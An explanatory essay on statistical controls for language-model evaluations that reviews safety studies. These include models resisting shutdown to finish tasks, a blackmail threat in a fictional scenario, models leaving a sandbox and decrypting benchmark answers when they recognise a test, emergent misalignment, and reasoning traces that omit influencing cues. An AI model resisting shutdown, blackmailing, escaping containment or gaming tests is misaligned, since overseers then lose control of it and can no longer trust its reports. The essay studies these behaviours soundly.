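Most of the increase now appears to come from adding a line at all. The difference attributable to the instruction's content is 31 − 29, or 2 points. Its standard error, ignoring the pairing, is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 100 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 100), or 6.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −11 to 15. The shop has good evidence that the extra line raises omissions, since the interval for that increase was about 8 to 30. It has no evidence that asking for brevity raises them further, but it can't rule out an effect as large as 15 points.

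Pairing could narrow the interval a good deal. Suppose 25 messages led to an omission under both lines, 6 only under "be brief" and 4 only under "It's Tuesday". The totals are still 31 and 29, but the standard error falls to 3.2 points and the interval narrows to about −4 to 8.

McNemar's test, which Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, use for comparisons of this kind, counts only the messages on which the two versions disagree. If b messages fail only under one version and c only under the other, the statistic is

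χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between the number of messages that failed only under one prompt and the number that failed only under the other, divided by the sum of the two numbers. If there is no real difference between the prompts, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Comparing "be brief" with "It's Tuesday" gives (6 − 4)² / 10 = 0.4. Comparing "be brief" with the original prompt, where 21 messages failed only with the line and 2 only without it, gives (21 − 2)² / 23, or about 15.7.

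A single control line is weak evidence because its own meaning may affect the model's behaviour. A line that mentions the day, for example, might make the model think of deadlines. Testing several irrelevant lines and several wordings of the instruction would be better. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of whether models abandon correct answers to questions in African languages when the user suggests a false one, used three wordings chosen in advance and averaged the results. Its intervals still don't cover untested wordings.

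*AfriSyCo* also has a more specific control. In one condition the user presents the false answer as correct, and in another the user names the same answer but tells the model not to rely on it. Comparing the two conditions helps to separate the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of merely mentioning it.

### Using the same random draws

The shop paired its results by message, but each run still used its own random draws. Coupled sampling pairs those too. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use a method that adds a random number Uₜ to the logarithm of each token's probability pₜ and picks the token with the highest total:

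next token = the t with the largest log pₜ + Uₜ

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Two runs that use the same random numbers will choose the same token whenever their token probabilities are identical, and usually when they are close.

In a simplified case, a single token decides whether the assistant gives the warning, and an edit to the input raises the chance of an omission from 12% to 14%. If each version is run with separate random draws, the two disagree in about 23% of pairs, nearly always by luck. Using the same draws for both reduces this to 2%, and the disagreements are always in the same direction. Sharing draws doesn't change the omission rates, but it takes far fewer runs to detect the difference between them.

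Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared models, not prompts. Coupling needed up to 75% fewer samples when the models were very similar, such as a model and its compressed copy, but saved almost none when they were very different. It should often save samples when comparing two versions of a prompt on one model, although the benefit will tend to fade in long answers once the two texts diverge. The method requires access to token probabilities, which many hosted products don't provide.

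Coupling, which means sampling both outputs with the same random numbers, suits differences between average rates. When a judge picks the better of two answers, coupling changes the quantity being measured, because it produces more ties. With separate draws, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit copy tied for first place among six models, but with shared draws the original came first alone. Coupling also removes only chance differences from sampling. If adding "be brief" changes behaviour because it makes the prompt longer, that effect will appear just as reliably with shared random numbers.

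### Swapping a patient's gender

Researchers often look for bias with a counterfactual edit, a change to the input meant to alter only one factor. They use similar edits to insert a suggested answer and see whether a model's reasoning trace mentions it. Yang and colleagues tested how much such results depend on a control edit.

One study took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender is clinically relevant. It swapped every gendered term, so that "he" became "she" and "male" became "female". An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions, a share called the flip rate. On its own, this flip rate looks like strong evidence of gender bias.

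As a control, another model paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence in each question. The flip rate was 14.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the first figure. A 70-billion-parameter version flipped less often, at 7.4% for gender changes and 6.0% for paraphrases. That difference was significant at the conventional 5% level (p = 0.038), so there was some evidence of a gender effect in the larger model, though the effect was much smaller than 7.4%.

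A control paraphrase must change about as many tokens as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their problem at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that changes 20% would therefore make the swap's effect look too small, and comparing a heavy rewrite with a light paraphrase would make the rewrite's effect look too large.

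To match the sizes of the edits, they measured the share of tokens that the gender swap changed, asked a model for a paraphrase that changed the same share, and told it the share each attempt had actually changed. They allowed up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. If every attempt missed, they generally used the closest one below the target. In one case the swap changed a single token, and the control replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". Of the 157 controls for edits of up to 5%, 153 were close enough, compared with only 43 of the 196 controls for edits above 20%.

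### Three ways to measure a change

The flip rate is easy to understand, but it needs a baseline because answers can flip even when the prompt hasn't changed. If every customer message has a 12% chance of an omission, two runs of the same prompt will disagree on about 21% of messages (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). The flip rate also misses any change in probability that leaves the answer the same, and it counts a change from yes to no the same as a change from no to yes.

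Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities directly. Let P and Q be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit, and let M be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂( P(k) / M(k) ) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂( Q(k) / M(k) )

where each sum covers all answers k. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. When the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer stays the same, so the flip rate usually misses the change, but the divergence is about 0.02. It would also be 0.02 if the probability rose from 85% to 95%, so this measure says nothing about direction. It requires the model's token probabilities and doesn't suit open-ended answers.

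A signed regression estimates direction. For each input i, the researcher codes a swap to female as dᵢ = +1 and a swap to male as −1, and records the change Δᵢ in the log-odds of an answer, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. The regression then fits

Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is whatever the swap doesn't explain. The coefficient β is the average shift towards the answer when a text becomes female. It can pick up a small, consistent tilt, but it will be near zero if the edit has large effects that cancel out, for example by making half the patients seem sicker and the other half healthier.

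### Re-testing a claim of bias

Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a study that had found models more sensitive than human experts to patients' gender and style of writing. MedPerturb has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, and needs resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits to the descriptions are swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases, and adding colourful language. Combining the three questions and four edits with two Llama models and five measures of change gives 120 tests.

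At the usual 5% threshold, about six of the 120 tests would give false alarms if none of the edits mattered. Hermann and colleagues point out that even six comparisons have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁶). The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it in groups of 12, which lowered the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004 and the expected number of false alarms from six to about 0.5. However, a stricter threshold also misses more real effects.

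Five of the 120 tests passed, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender. These count as fewer than five separate findings, because they cover only two of the three questions and several measures detected the same changes. The largest excess in flips was 17 points, on the question about managing at home. Some of the controls for colourful language changed too few tokens, which may exaggerate the effect, although Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains it.

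Yang and colleagues also ran each prompt ten times to see whether the effects of the edits at least exceeded ordinary sampling noise. They did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. But 12 of those 14 failed against the paraphrase baseline, so repeating the unchanged prompt is not a sufficient control. The two comparisons also used different statistics, and the paraphrase test was more demanding in other ways. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how many of the 12 failed because of the paraphrases alone.

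The same question applies to *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which swapped gender and first name in more than 9,000 emergency cases and asked five models how urgent each was. Flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%, all above the 5% threshold set in advance. Gemini 3 Flash had a flip rate of 11.7%, compared with 0.4% expected from random variation alone. These comparisons rule out random variation but not general sensitivity to wording. The direction of the flips is better evidence that gender affected the ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent rating about 2.15 times as often as it did the male version, and there is no obvious reason why general sensitivity to wording would favour one gender so consistently.

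### Could the test have found an effect?

A method that rejects nearly everything may be too strict. Yang and colleagues checked this with a positive control, an edit that should have a very large effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 points more than with paraphrases, and the larger model did so in 96%, 96 points more than with paraphrases. As a negative control, they kept the question but made the patient one year older. On the smaller model, only one of the five measures crossed the 5% threshold, and it did so narrowly (p = 0.046).

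A less extreme case is more informative. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. In the 32-billion-parameter model, swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But making a biography female cut the odds of "professor" by nearly 40% (a regression coefficient of about −0.49). The model was usually so confident that this rarely changed its answer. The method can therefore detect a gender effect and show that it matters little for clear-cut biographies, though it might matter more for ambiguous ones.

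Yang and colleagues did not use the regression in every test. On DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, changing the described person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" in the larger Llama model by an average of 1.00. That is a large shift, yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The measures used here mostly capture the size of a change. A paraphrase that raises the log-odds of half the decisions by one unit and lowers the rest by one can therefore look as disruptive as a change of race that raises them all, even though only the change of race shifts the decisions consistently in one direction. Failing to exceed the baseline is thus weak evidence that the model treats the groups alike.

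Such a null result means only that the test didn't distinguish the edit from the baseline. A test with 100 patient descriptions could easily miss a modest effect. Paraphrases can also change meaning, particularly in medical texts, where a different word may make a patient sound less reliable. This raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. To argue that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to decide how large an effect would matter and show that the whole interval lies below it. The shop's interval of −11 to 15 points is far too wide to show this.

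A null result also doesn't mean the model is safe to use. A hospital has reason to worry about a model that changes 15% of its diagnoses when a patient's gender changes, whether or not a paraphrase would change as many. The control does affect which remedy is likely to work. If any rewording makes the model's diagnoses unstable, training it to ignore gender will not fix the problem.

### Factors that matter only together

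All these comparisons change one factor against a single background, and the background may decide the result. Suppose the shop considers two new rules for another assistant, a 50-word limit and a compulsory apology. It tests all four combinations and gets these omission rates:

| | No word limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| No apology | 10% | 12% |
| Compulsory apology | 11% | 60% |

Testing one rule at a time would have shown increases of 2 points and 1 point, so the shop would have expected about 13% with both. The actual rate is 60%, perhaps because a short reply has room for an apology or a warning but not both. The extra 47 points are the interaction, the part of the combined effect that the separate effects don't predict.

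Removing one rule at a time from the combined prompt would mislead the shop in another way. Dropping the word limit lowers the rate by 49 points, and dropping the apology lowers it by 48. Each rule then seems to cause almost all of the 50-point increase, and the two effects add up to 97 points.

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors, as in the table. It is worth the extra runs when people will use the factors together, or when a claim is supposed to hold beyond one particular prompt. Each factor with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so ten such factors need 1,024. Estimating an interaction as precisely as the average effect of a single factor takes about four times as many runs, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. The factors must also be able to vary separately. *Green Shielding* (2026), a study of how users' phrasing affects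 models, avoided factors such as the confidence of a user's mistaken belief, which can't exist without the belief.

An interaction can reverse an effect. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compared answers in English and Norwegian. When the prompt was in English, English answers were about 224 words longer than Norwegian ones. When the prompt was in Norwegian, English answers were about 76 words shorter according to the fitted model. The claim that models write less in Norwegian would therefore hold only for English prompts.

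Jadhav and colleagues tested whether prompt constraints interact in code generation. They combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, and ran five older OpenAI models on 164 programming problems. GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% with a plain prompt. If the separate effects of JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency added up, it would have solved 85.4% with all three, but it solved 73.2%. All eight combinations of three constraints scored lower than this kind of sum predicted for GPT-4o mini, but the GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern.

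The combination hardly lowered GPT-4o mini's score compared with the plain prompt, but the separate gains did not add up. The eight shortfalls are also not independent, because every prediction uses the same plain-prompt score. Each prediction adds three gains measured from that score, so if the plain-prompt score was 2 points too low by chance, every interaction would look 4 points worse. Jadhav and colleagues ran each problem only once per condition, so they can't rule this out. The prompts with more constraints were also longer, which is another possible explanation for the shortfalls. Jadhav and colleagues left the reasoning model o3-mini out of the analysis because each of its separate gains was 20 to 30 points on a base of 59.8%, and adding three of them predicts a score above 100%.

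Young and Matthews found a case in which testing one factor alone would have given the wrong answer about bias. When they swapped name and gender together, Gemini 3 Flash rated the female version less urgent 1.34 times as often as the male version. When they swapped gender alone, the ratio was 1.00 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.57 for DeepSeek-V3.1. An audit that changed only gender would therefore have found the bias in DeepSeek-V3.1 but missed it in Gemini 3 Flash.

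## How do you rule out other explanations of a result?

The 31 replies without the refund warning don't establish that the shop's assistant hides deadlines from customers, because it may have overlooked them. More runs would make the count more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers try to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. For example, refusal rate is a poor measure of safety in conversations about suicide, because a model that refused every question on the subject would score well but never direct anyone to human help. Ryan reports this example, which comes from Anthropic, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

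One check is to compare many models' scores on several tests. If the tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If mathematics scores correlate just as strongly with reading scores, both may just reflect how capable the model is overall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces both criteria to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl.

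### How well benchmarks fit their names

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. To find them, they searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for keywords and screened the 2,189 matches with a language model. They then divided the remaining 522 among 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
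|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Takes all its questions from whatever data was readily available | 12.3% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition most researchers would accept. Convenient data can also narrow what a test measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

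The reviewers had to use their own judgment, and on 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024. Of the nine benchmarks in its safety category, Gupta and colleagues counted four without a definition and eight without a human baseline.

To find out whether a benchmark measures the wrong thing, researchers have to name a rival explanation for its scores and run an experiment in which the rival and the original explanation predict different results. Showing that the benchmark doesn't define what it measures isn't enough.

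### Survival or finishing the job

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a notice that using the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

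The models may have resisted shutdown merely to finish the problems they had been told to solve, though many readers took the resistance as a sign of self-preservation. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow a shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions put allowing shutdown above every other instruction.

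Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested the rival explanation in 2025 with a similar set-up. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, with directions on how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
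| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

Anything except immediately requesting the next problem counted as non-compliance, even if the model only paused to save its work. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions.

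The condition with the shutdown after the task is the most informative. A survival drive would produce as much resistance then as before the task was finished, while a goal of only finishing the task would produce none. The results with the clarified instructions are harder to interpret because two things changed. The new instructions gave shutdown top priority, and they told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept shutdown by no longer issuing commands. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore confusion about how to comply. When Gemini complied despite the threat of a wipe, it still had the instruction to prioritise shutdown, so that result shows that the instruction outweighed any survival drive but doesn't rule one out.

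A member of the original team replied online that the team had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive, and agreed that task completion explained much of it. They disagreed about how much the clarified prompts proved. The researcher argued that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. Finding one that produces a behaviour developers have trained against is harder, so the length of the search matters, and this team had found the resistance on about its second attempt. Thorstad instead stresses that the evidence is narrow, since it covers one harmless task and most of the persistent resistance occurred in a single model.

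Other critics objected that trying to finish the task is what makes shutdown resistance worrying. A system can't achieve a goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a developer can add a line to the prompt to override a goal set there, but can't do the same for a goal that the model carries across contexts. This answer is reassuring only to the extent that such lines keep working in new situations, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that theirs would.

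Their explanation also does not necessarily extend to other experiments. Thorstad describes one in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. When the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement would have the same goals, most still resorted to blackmail. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

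### Bad data or merely unusual data

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. A model trained on harmful examples such as insecure code may learn something general from them, perhaps how to play a villain. A simpler possible explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which further training overwrites what a network learned earlier. In that case, training on unusual data of any kind might weaken the effects of the model's safety training.

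To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained their two models on harmless data, repeating earlier experiments by Woodruff and Bostock. The first model was trained on 5,000 examples of unpopular taste, and the second on 200 correctly answered questions about manure and similar subjects. The first model's misalignment rate was the 5.88% already mentioned, and the second's was 4.52% (47 of 1,039 coherent responses). The second model reached that rate after about 40 updates to its weights, compared with about 940 for the first.

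These rates are a baseline that results from harmful data need to exceed. Gupta and colleagues cite a rate of 4.01% for a model trained on deliberately bad code, which is no higher than the rates from harmless data. But that figure comes from another study, and differences in judging alone can change such rates by several points. A fair comparison would train copies of one model for equally long on harmful, unusual and ordinary data, then put the same questions to each copy and to the original model without this training. Without the original model's rate, we can't tell how much of the 5.88% came from the training.

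The baseline matters much less for large effects. In a study of emergent misalignment, Gupta and colleagues used the same judge and scoring method and measured a rate of 32.71% for a model trained on legal material. Even a baseline of 5.88% would account for less than a fifth of that rate.

The harmless datasets don't show which rival explanation is right either. Of the 1,200 responses from each model, 24% of the first model's and 13% of the second's were too garbled to count. That fits general damage from training, though we again need the original model's share for comparison. A model trained to express a liking for things most people dislike may also be learning to be contrary, which is somewhat similar to learning to play a villain. The questions about manure are a better control in that respect.

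### Lying or playing a liar

In tests of deception, the rival explanation is often part of the prompt. One scenario in DeceptionBench tells the model that it is planning to pose as a stock analyst and recommend fake stocks, then asks how it will convince investors. A model that answers in character produces a plan to deceive people, but it is also following the prompt. Gupta and colleagues make the same criticism of MASK, another deception benchmark that relies on role-play.

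To test whether a model lied because it was playing a dishonest role, a researcher could keep the facts and the reward for lying the same and change only the role. The model would be an ordinary assistant in one version, a dishonest analyst in another and an honest analyst in a third. If it lied only as the dishonest analyst, role-play would explain the result, but if it also lied as an ordinary assistant, it would not need a dishonest role to lie.

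Such a test also needs negative controls, cases where the model says something false but deceives nobody. Gupta and colleagues wrote several to check deception probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations. In one, the model plays an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse for late work, and in another it plays "Wrong Answers Only" and describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. A probe that marks these responses as deceptive is detecting false statements rather than attempts to mislead.

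A lie told in role-play can still do harm. If a company tells a model to act as a pushy salesperson, a customer who believes its false claims loses money whatever the reason for them. The explanation helps predict when the lies will stop. If the role causes them, removing the role from the prompt should be enough.

### When the model recognises a test

All these experiments share a possible confound called evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Gemini's reasoning traces in the shutdown experiment contain signs of it. Of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply at once, 33% under the original instructions and 89% when it was warned in advance included speculation in the traces about whether the notice was part of the puzzle. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

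Suppose a model misbehaves in a share a of the runs that it treats as tests and a share b of the others. If it treats a share s of all runs as tests, then

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it identifies as tests and 10% of all other runs, and it identifies 30% of its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 7.3%. A successor with the same two rates that identifies 90% of its tests has a measured rate of 1.9%. If the successor mistook only 5% of real tasks for tests, it would still misbehave in about 9.6% of real tasks.

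Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it ran through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

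Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model didn't put into words. An investigator examined the model's internal states in transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

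A comparison of the other two models suggests that awareness alone doesn't explain how often a model leaves the sandbox. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, but Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. This is weak evidence, because the awareness scores come from different transcripts, and two models may recognise a test equally often but react to it differently.

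One way to measure the reaction is to tell a model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In an environment that tempts models to cheat, adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

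The author calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment. The contrast with Fable 5.1 makes it less likely that any added line would have the same effect, but the study included no control edit. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Testing a line about a benchmark of computing speed would help to separate this explanation from the effect of mentioning a test, since that line mentions a test but not behaviour.

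Safety testers mostly need the opposite experiment, in which the model stops treating the situation as a test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked in an earlier Mythos model's activations for signs of unspoken awareness of being tested, and studied what happened when it suppressed them. Testers can also review transcripts of real work, where there is no test to recognise. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic drew on transcripts of internal use as well as outside testing. But ordinary work rarely includes the dangerous situations that testers create on purpose.

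Comparing runs where a model mentions being tested with runs where it doesn't isn't enough to isolate the effect of test awareness. The scenarios that look most artificial may also be the most tempting, so the two groups could differ in temptation as well as awareness.

A model that recognises a test can also get a misleading score for ability. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Those answers were correct but were not evidence of skill at searching.

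### Lessons from talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, with 1970s research on whether apes could master human language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming should avoid the same mistakes.

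The shutdown dispute shows how easily an observer can mistake a model's attempt to finish its mathematics for a survival drive. The blackmail experiment became famous as a striking story, but a striking story doesn't show how often such a thing would happen. A theory of deception also needs to exclude acting, or an actor's lines could count as lies. However, researchers can replace anecdotes with measurements more easily with language models than they could with apes. For example, Rajamanoharan and Nanda could repeat their experiment 1,000 times and change one sentence between conditions.

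The best reply predates the comparison and addresses a stricter form of scepticism. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, considers the rule that behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. One such reason might be that the system connects words to things in the world. Rushing argues that this rule absurdly implies that failing a test would be evidence that the system has the theoretically important feature.

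For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has the feature, and that systems with it have the ability half the time, while systems without it never do. The overall chance of the ability is then 10%. Suppose also that, among systems with the feature, passing a test raises the chance of the ability from 50% to 80%. For the test to be no evidence when we don't know whether the feature is present, the overall chance must stay at 10% after a pass. Passing must therefore lower the chance of the feature from 20% to 12.5% (0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10), and failing must raise it.

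Rushing's argument refutes a rule that ignores behaviour, but Summerfield and colleagues can accept that argument and still ask for controls. Behaviour favours one explanation over another only to the extent that the first predicts it better. If a survival drive and a wish to finish the task would each produce resistance in 90% of runs, observing resistance doesn't favour either explanation.

If a model resists shutdown during a task, shutting it down after the task can show whether the cause is a survival drive or a wish to finish. Suppose a survival drive would cause resistance in half of these later shutdowns, and a wish to finish would cause none. Each run in which the model complies then favours the wish to finish by 2 to 1, and ten independent compliant runs favour it by about 1,000 to 1. But if a survival drive would cause resistance in only one run in 1,000, even 1,000 compliant runs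 would favour the wish to finish by less than 3 to 1. Choosing between those two predictions requires a theory of what a survival drive in a language model would do.

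## Does a model's written reasoning mention what influenced its answer?

Part of the evidence in the shutdown experiments came from Gemini's reasoning traces, some of which included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. A trace can point to an explanation the researchers hadn't considered. But if models often leave out of their traces what influenced their behaviour, nobody can tell how many of the other runs involved the same speculation.

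Researchers estimate how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by adding a cue to the input, usually a hint that suggests an answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. The cue test checks only one small part of faithfulness, because it covers a single influence that the researcher already knows about.

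### The cue test step by step

The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with an added cue such as "A professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a wrong option the model did not choose the first time. If the answer stays the same, the researcher sets the question aside, because nothing suggests that the cue had an effect. If the answer changes to B, a person or a judge model reads the reasoning trace and records whether it mentions the cue. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these traces that mention the cue.

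Some answers would have moved to B without the cue, because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a researcher asks 400 questions with four options each. With the cue, 100 answers move to the cued option, and 40 move to one of the two remaining options. If chance moves are spread evenly over the options, about 20 of the 100 moves to the cued option were also chance. The cue then caused about 80. If 32 traces mention it, the acknowledgement rate is 32% before the correction and 32/80, or 40%, after it. With k options, s moves to the cued option, u moves to other options and m mentions, the formula is

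corrected rate = m / ( s − u/(k − 2) )

The correction assumes that all 32 mentions belong to answers that the cue changed. If the traces behind the 20 chance moves mention the cue just as often, the original 32% is correct. Wrong options are also rarely equally tempting, so chance moves may not spread evenly across them. A direct check is to run every question again without the cue, or with an irrelevant line as a control edit, and count how many answers move to B.

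Good study design reduces the need to correct results for mistakes and lucky guesses. *CRoS* (2026), which studies how to train models to write more faithful traces, uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a later wrong answer is less likely to be an ordinary mistake. Its questions are also open-ended, because a model that writes its own answer will rarely guess the hinted one.

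### Acknowledgement rates so far

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they used cues such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern in position, or an opinion attributed to an authority. The cues swayed the models' answers to difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue, using questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

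Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions from the same two sources, once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, all six cues pointed to the same wrong answer. The five cues that added text moved 10,276 answers to the cued option. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models did not consistently acknowledge cues more often.

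Young also scored the same traces in two stages. The first stage accepts any trace that contains certain phrases, such as "the professor said". In the second, three other judge models vote on the remaining traces. Both sets of rates appear below.

| What the cue says | Claude Sonnet 4 | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
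| Tags around the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor cue has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because the scorers look for different things. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue, while the phrase search accepts any mention. If a trace says "The professor says B, but let me work it out" and then argues for B on other grounds, it passes the phrase search but may fail with Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking of the models also depends on the scorer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the two-stage method, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. Young had no human labels to check which scorer is more accurate.

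The overall rate also depends on how many answers each cue changes. The unauthorized answer changed 3,232 answers and the supposed earlier answer only 650, so the overall rate mostly reflects cues with high acknowledgement rates. Weighting the five cues equally would lower it from 69.7% to 63.3%. Two models with the same acknowledgement rate for each cue could still have different overall rates if different cues change their answers.

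Young counts every move to the cued option as an effect of the cue, without correcting for chance. The sixth cue, which only reordered the options so that the cued one came first, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It moved 186 answers, about 3% of its runs. Even if all of these moves were chance and every other cue had as many, they would make up only about 9% of the 10,276 cases. But they would make up 29% of the cases for the cue about a supposed earlier answer, and correcting for them would raise its acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%. This is only an estimate, because reordering options is a different change from adding a line, but it suggests that the lowest rate in the table is also the least certain.

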